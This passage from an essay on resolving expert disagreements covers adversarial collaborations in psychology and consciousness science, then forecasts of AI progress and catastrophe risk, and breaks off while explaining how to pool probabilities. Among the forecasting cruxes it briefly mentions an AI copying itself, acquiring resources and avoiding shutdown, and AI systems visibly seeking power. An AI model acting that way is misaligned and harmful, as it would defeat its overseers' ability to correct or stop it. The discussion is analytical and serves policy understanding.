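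The gap can also be measured as a ratio. Camp A's estimate is now 20 times Camp B's. That ratio will fall to 7.5 if the surveys find the gene and rise to 40 if they don't, so by this measure finding the gene brings the camps closer together. For an outsider, the more useful test is whether the camps would recommend the same action. Suppose everyone agrees that a ban is worthwhile if the risk is above 3 percent. At present only Camp A wants a ban. If the surveys find the gene, both camps will want one, even though their estimates will be further apart in percentage points than before.

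### Adversarial collaboration

A crux is useful only if someone finds out the answer and the camps stand by what they said it would mean. Adversarial collaboration is meant to ensure both. Opponents design a study together and agree in advance on what would count for or against each side. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented this as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). In their *Erratum* (2001), they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had done much the same thing in 1988.

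The 2001 dispute was about a famous puzzle in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical one.

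Some later studies asked how many women like Linda fit each description, instead of asking for probabilities. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistakes people still made were partly due to misunderstanding the question. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" does. On that reading, a higher number than for bank tellers alone is correct. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to misread, and predicted that the mistake would disappear. Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

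Separate groups of students each estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In some experiments they also estimated the numbers in unrelated categories, such as high school teachers.

| Average estimate out of 100 | One extra category | No extra category | Five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| The two descriptions joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
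| The two descriptions joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman, since Hertwig's wording made no difference. Hertwig then proposed dropping the extra category, and with his wording the mistake disappeared. Kahneman proposed adding several categories, and it came back. Neither man had expected this, and they still disagreed about why it happened. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that in some conditions people do not simply judge by resemblance. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication with 1,032 people. The mistake appeared again with Linda, though not with a similar story about a man called James, and the results did not support the ambiguity explanation.

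Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman wrote rules for others who want to try the method. Before the study, each side should name results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and say how it would interpret results it did not expect. The researchers who ran the obesity trials skipped this step. The arbiter records the answers, controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. Everyone should expect the first study to be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. They should work quickly, because delay causes discord.

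### A test of two theories of consciousness

In the best-known recent example, which took seven years, leading supporters of two theories of consciousness worked with neutral researchers to agree on predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain's cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), a few months before anyone announced results.

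*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reported the outcome. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 of the 256 participants and magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. Participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each image was easy to see and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data without the theories' supporters.

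| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Prediction: at the back, and adding data from the front does not help to identify the image. Result: as predicted. | Prediction: at the front too. Result: the front distinguished faces from objects, but mostly did not register which way a face was turned. |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Prediction: activity at the back lasts as long as the image. Result: yes for the type of image, but not for which way a face was turned. | Prediction: a burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears. Result: only the first burst. |
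| Which areas act together? | Prediction: areas at the back stay synchronised throughout. Result: only brief synchrony. | Prediction: the front briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects. Result: not on the agreed measure, but yes on a second, exploratory one. |

Both theories had some success, but their failures are more informative. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex picked up the predicted pair of bursts. Ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect the pattern. The missing synchrony at the back of the brain is a less certain problem for integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to that test. The theory's success on the first prediction is weak evidence for it, since everyone had agreed beforehand that the prediction was not critical to the theory.

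The study also tested only each theory's claims about where consciousness is located in the brain and how activity there should behave. Supporters could change those claims and keep their theory's mathematical or computational core. The neutral researchers gave no overall verdict and let each side publish its own interpretation. Supporters of both theories have continued to work together, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for similar tests on other primates and mice.

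### The letter from a third camp

In September 2023, three months after the consortium first presented its results, 124 experts signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The New York Times (2025) reports that one of the letter's authors, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, had reviewed the study for *Nature* and doubted that it tested the theories in a meaningful way. Lau has developed a rival theory of consciousness. The signatories complained that the experiment did not test the fundamental claims of integrated information theory, and that the theory implies that even plants might be slightly conscious. They defended the charge at greater length in Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*

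In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied that their theory starts from conscious experience and works towards the brain, whereas most of their critics start from computation. They saw the accusation as a sign of crisis in the critics' approach. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025), Gomez-Marin and Seth assessed the accusation critically and looked for positive lessons in the dispute.

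The collaborators had agreed on what would count as a test between their two theories, but their agreement did not bind anyone else. The letter reopened the question of what a scientific theory of consciousness has to explain, which no brain scan could have answered. A funder should judge the letter's two complaints separately. The first, that the experiment leaves the core of the theory untested, is fair, and the consortium itself says the core is difficult to test directly. The second is about plants, and the theory's surprising implication there may be a reason to doubt it but does not make it unscientific.

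Lau says the study does not seem to have changed the debate between the theories. Anil Seth, who admired it, told The New York Times that the best we can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". Those other people include outsiders, who can learn from a failed prediction even if the theorist who made it does not. A funder could guard against a letter like this one by asking a third camp to comment on the design before the work begins.

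### Help from language models

Seven years is too long to wait for most decisions, and much of the early work is establishing what each side claims. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used large language models for part of that work. Two camps of psychologists disagreed about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display, and specifically whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live.

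The models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to identify the central disagreements, and suggested experiments. The researchers then refined the designs and ran two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and overestimated it more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

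This is a better outcome than the consciousness researchers had, but the study did not compare AI-assisted collaboration with ordinary collaboration, so the models may not have caused it. The dispute was also easier, because both camps agreed that they should measure the percentage people reported. The geneticists and ecologists who argue about GM crops have not yet agreed on what to measure.

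## AI risk: eliciting forecasts from camps that dispute forecasting

Both camps in the GM crop dispute agree that measuring something would help, but some people in the AI dispute object to forecasting itself. They say that writing scenarios that assign dates to future events makes sense only to someone who already holds the other side's view. Since 2022, researchers have tried to get comparable numerical forecasts from the camps anyway.

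### The camps in late 2026

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, sorts the public debate into three camps. The "doomers" warn of catastrophe, and most of them work in AI companies, universities or both. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity. The report also counts Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, although critics call it hypocritical to warn about a technology while selling it. The accelerationists, such as Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks, want faster progress and oppose regulation. Between them are large companies such as Google and Microsoft, which talk about safety and try to keep regulation to a minimum.

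Three camps may be too few. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the debate's odd alliances to clashing worldviews. For instance, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill.

Someone who wants forecasts needs to know how each group thinks people can learn about the future, and people on the same side of the debate can disagree about this. eNCA groups LeCun with Andreessen, but LeCun disputes the forecasts of people worried about AI, while Andreessen calls their arguments untestable. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, writes detailed scenarios and builds models to put dates on them. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, give probabilities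 and tend to assume that the world changes slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and doubt that anyone can say much about the society it will eventually produce.

### Two worldviews with different cruxes

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superhuman during 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI changes society only as people put it to use. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

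The AI 2027 team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035, or 2045, or whatever year AI would have transformed the world by, and considered it a weakness that their opponents offered no scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that this kind of forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the AI 2027 team's worldview. They use "worldview" to mean a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, predictions, ways of reading evidence, and possibly values that reinforce each other.

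Narayanan and Kapoor give a corrective answer to the question "What will the world look like once AI has transformed it?" The question presupposes a transformation that follows from the technology. They think the outcome depends heavily on choices that people and institutions have yet to make, so there is no single scenario to describe. They add that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but not about computers.

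The two sides also disagree about which questions their dispute depends on. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and was surprised that his opponents hardly mention it. They leave it aside because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology. In their view, even if an AI had improved its own design, hospitals would still have to change their procedures before they could use it. They say that Alexander's list of key questions differs so much from their own that if they replied point by point, the two sides would only keep talking past each other.

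Some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what people can predict. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that most of its predictions about social effects pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Those failures are the kind they would expect, though one essay is a small sample.

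Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to forecast narrower things. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Alexander disagreed, arguing that nothing in evolution pushed humans to be as good at forecasting as anything could be. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that comes close to testing the prediction. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The prediction has held so far, but the professionals have lost nearly all of their lead, and the next few contests should inform both camps.

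### Assumptions behind a refusal

Forecasters argue that people who decline to give numbers still make assumptions about probability, but leave them unstated. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. An official who compares only expected costs should reject it only if the chance of the catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. If she rejects it because the chance is "unknowable", she has acted as though it were below that figure without stating an estimate that others could challenge.

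A stated forecast can also be instructive when it is wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario and found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75 percent. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) argues more generally that assigning likelihoods to outcomes, and updating them, can help anyone who has to act under uncertainty.

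Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means preparing institutions to cope with surprises so that less depends on predicting them. This is a good reply for measures worth taking in almost any future, such as better reporting of AI accidents, but a weaker one for a very costly measure that is hard to justify unless the danger is real and close, such as a pause in AI development. Anyone who supports or opposes a pause relies on some view of how likely and how near the danger is. Whether governments should use published probabilities of extinction to decide on a pause is a separate dispute.

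### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to get both experts and superforecasters to quantify and debate the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

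The AI experts and superforecasters had four months and a reason to persuade each other, but they barely changed their forecasts. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after that.

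The tournament asked 172 questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
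| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Those odds overstate the evidence because they treat the results as independent. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

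The experts also did worse on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue.

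The correlations the institute found between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. The people with the best short-term records were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so the institute could not use those records, as it had hoped, to tell whose long-term forecasts to trust.

This was a weak test, though. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, so better forecasters had little chance to stand out. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may also have little to do with skill at predicting AI. On these records, an outsider has no reason to prefer the superforecasters' long-term figure to the experts', or the reverse. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

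Later forecasts of AI progress also mostly underestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a reader would have done well to expect what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd has some stake in the conclusion, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but counts that article among the underestimates. AI companies profit from excitement about AI, but their forecasts of the speed of progress were still closer than most, which weakens the case for discounting them on that ground. The forecasts did not cover safety, so this result is not evidence that the companies are right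 about it.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The tournament did not establish whether the two sides had understood each other. In April and May 2023 the same institute ran a smaller and more intensive study, in which 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned spent eight weeks reading, discussing the subject and meeting by video call. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

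Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. The concerned group therefore represents one well-connected camp better than it represents AI experts in general.

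The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
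| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small changes in the first two rows had little to do with argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

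The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Unlike many people in Field's survey, these sceptics knew the case for concern and still rejected it.

The researchers then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted a demonstration and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while a negative result would reassure the concerned, because several more years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. But the participants' answers implied that knowing the result would shrink the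 gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The scale compares each question with an oracle that simply tells participants whether the catastrophe will happen, so even a question with a low score can be important. At least half of the participants in each group had some question that was 5 to 10 percent as informative as the oracle. In the paper's example of a question at that level, a concerned participant starts at 25 percent and sees a one-in-five chance of an outcome that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. Any other outcome would raise it to 29.7 percent. The lower figure would cut her estimate by three quarters, which most people would consider important.

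The larger difficulty is that the two camps mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, or whether researchers can make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. Funding alignment research might therefore change the concerned participants' minds but not the sceptics'. AI's near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, were not a strong crux for either side.

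Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is most likely because people trust their peers to notice important evidence, though conformity could produce the same answers. Either way, members of a camp are likely to change their minds together, so an outsider who later sees ten of them do so should not count that as ten separate judgments.

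The last row of the table may matter most to an outsider. The concerned group's estimate for 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but over 1,000 years, and with a wider set of harms that included extinction, the death of half the population and very low well-being, the medians were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The sceptics expected AI to become powerful and quite possibly to do great harm, but much later. Many of them also considered their own figures for extinction worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

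I would not give much weight to the agreement over 1,000 years. No one has a record of accurate forecasts that far ahead, and people who fear different things within a broad category can give similar numbers for it. But the agreement does show that "by 2100" was a framing choice. A minister who asks only about this century will hear that the camps are far apart in their views, although their answers about the longer future suggest something closer to a disagreement about timing.

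The camps also started from different comparisons. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned camp from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both observations are true, and no crux that resolves by 2030 will settle which is the better guide to AI. As in the podcast debate, the camps disagreed largely about forecasts, but here their forecasts depended on which comparison they had already chosen.

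### How wording moves the answers

Small changes in wording can move expert forecasts by decades. The best-known example, now dated because the field has changed so much, is AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question was about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another was about when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

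The second date is 69 years later, but it should be no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. Besides being worded differently, the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, which may have led people to picture a surgeon or a lorry driver and think of obstacles. A newspaper could have truthfully reported either date as the experts' view. An outsider should ask for both versions and treat the difference between them as a rough measure of how firm the opinion is.

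The Forecasting Research Institute's current survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has also had trouble with wording. Since 2025 it has regularly asked AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters about AI. For some questions with no obvious way to resolve, it asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will later conclude. Readers can easily mistake these predictions about other people's opinions for predictions about AI. The institute revised the panel's launch report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error involving one of these questions.

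Precise wording can produce odd results too. In mid-2026 the median panellist gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The institute was right to stick to its wording, since a forecast is not much use if its meaning can change afterwards. But the 50 percent figure is a poor guide for a reader who wants to know whether governments will intervene in AI at all.

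### Expert forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median forecast for when that would happen, assuming it did, was 2050.

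The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misreport it. For someone whose answers matched the medians, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The experts' 75 percent date was 2065, which gives 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. Even odds would therefore fall between those dates, in the late 2050s. A footnote in the announcement also defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the *best* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. That bar is higher in one respect, which is another reason not to attach much meaning to a single year.

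The panel rates technologies' impact on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both this survey and the previous summer's, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, but on this panel they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

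The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, asked about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

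The tenth wave, in June and July, covered benefits under similar scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Across the two waves, one panel answered both the worriers' question and the accelerationists' question. The answers suggest that the same rapid progress would bring both the extra danger and the extra decade of life, so a government has to consider both when judging it.

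These surveys may already be out of date. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. In the AI Futures Project's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a figure that high by November. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones.

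| Who, and when in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, April–May | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November | A superhuman AI researcher exists | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

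Part of the difference between these forecasts comes from definitions. An AI company could have a superhuman researcher in its laboratory long before it sold one at an acceptable price. But an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would come close to meeting the panel's definition too, so most of the gap looks like real disagreement. The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR's estimate.

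The AI Futures Project reached its date in several ways, including extrapolations from recent progress, from Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated, and from AI company staff's reports of their own productivity. Most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so an error in those sources would affect several dates at once, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group wrote quickly and acknowledged that its modelling might contain mistakes, but thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

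Its forecasts have also moved back and forth. When *AI 2027* came out, three of its authors had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. Later that year their dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the dates moved closer again in November. Forecasters should change their minds in response to new evidence, but such large changes within 18 months suggest that nobody should build a plan around one year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is himself very worried about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks that some people are overreacting. He recommends a plan that works whether or not one arrives that year.

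### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the two sides. It began at a workshop that July, where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of a statement of what the two sides shared.

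Both camps expected that in early 2029 the world would "probably still look basically like it does today". Most people would still have jobs, and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". Narayanan and Kapoor agreed because they did not expect systems with that ability soon. *AI 2027* agreed "only barely", since its median dates were only a little later.

Ten months later, AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and since 2000 there had been a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions always behave sensibly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the solutions can sometimes "blow up". According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the problem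 in 88 hours.

Whether this refutes the joint forecast depends on words that the essay did not define, such as "independently" and "new science". On independence, people chose the problem and set the agents to work, and Quanta's standfirst credits "mathematicians at OpenAI". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same equations, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. On new science, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians say they aren't learning much from the solution. A defender of the forecast could argue that science means understanding, and that a proof that adds little understanding doesn't qualify.

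That defence seems strained to me. A proof of something nobody had been able to prove is a discovery in the ordinary sense, and the essay made no exception for discoveries that people find unilluminating. The word "independently" offers a better defence, but the essay's forecast was for early 2029, so this defence would now require AI to make little further progress towards independence for more than two years. Both camps appear to have been too cautious about this part of the forecast.

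The expert panel's second wave asked a better question, the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). This wording avoids any argument about whether AI worked independently, so the Navier–Stokes result settles the question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. It happened in 2026, about a year after the survey. That doesn't show that the forecast was bad, but the median expert had left a 40 percent chance that it would take more than 15 years.

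These two camps made the same mistake, although rivals are less likely to do so than colleagues. Both had based their expectations on the same public evidence about the AI systems of 2025, and the *AI 2027* team had just moved its dates later, towards its opponents' view. A year later the team moved its dates much earlier. An outsider should therefore treat a joint forecast as the two camps' opinion at the time they made it, and ask for a new one when the evidence changes.

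The Navier–Stokes result counts more against the forecast Narayanan and Kapoor signed than against their theory. The rest of that joint forecast, including the part about jobs, could still come true. They had written earlier that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their theory, because it is about how slowly society puts AI to use. But they also conceded that the whole theory is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research is therefore closer to a test of the theory than any mathematical result is, even though Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard self-improvement as a crux.

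The shared policies have lasted better than the shared forecast, because both sides chose measures they thought would make sense however fast AI developed. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current systems control nuclear weapons or hold other power over life and death, or run companies and government decisions on their own. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, the law to protect whistleblowers, and governments to hire people who can follow the technology. They also think that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

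The two camps have different reasons for the policies they both support. Narayanan and Kapoor think that outside controls can do much to keep AI safe, while *AI 2027* predicts that such controls would fail against superhuman systems and treats alignment as essential. A legislator can require audits without deciding who is right. The shared policies do not include a pause in development, which Lifland and colleagues now call incredibly urgent if superhuman AI researchers are coming in 2027. The case for a pause depends on the timing that the two camps dispute, so a government considering one cannot rely on their common ground.

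## Combining the answers, and when to keep them apart

A government that hears very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe from two camps may want a single figure. The obvious way to get one is pooling, which means using a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one. In a framing dispute, however, the pooled figure doesn't show that the experts were answering different questions.

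### What has to be true first

Experts' probabilities should be combined only if they are for the same event, defined in the same way. This is easy to get wrong. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at one point describes the concerned camp's figure in the 2023 adversarial collaboration as a probability of extinction, but the question also counted a collapse lasting at least a million years. Averaging that figure with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction would combine answers to two different questions.

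Experts' answers can be combined only if they also make the same assumptions about what people will do. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) compared AI with asteroids. A forecaster can estimate the danger from asteroids while ignoring attempts to deflect them. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want that, so "the risk if nobody takes precautions" has no clear meaning. If one expert puts the risk at 20 percent assuming governments do nothing, and another puts it at 0.12 percent assuming they step in, the two may not disagree.

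Finally, each expert has to believe the answer they give. A zero written in protest does not qualify, nor does a guess about what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because nobody can wait until 2100 to score the forecasts themselves. The method's designers argue that this encourages people to report their real views. But now that the 2022 medians are public, a participant in a second tournament could score well by staying close to them.

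### Two formulas, two answers

The adversarial collaboration meets these conditions better than most studies because both camps answered the same carefully defined question after eight weeks of discussion. The final median answers were 20 percent for the concerned camp and 0.12 percent for the sceptics. Suppose an outsider treats each camp as a single expert and gives them equal weight.

The linear average multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1:

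p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here it gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 10.06 percent.

The other common formula works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The pooled odds are the geometric mean of the experts' odds:

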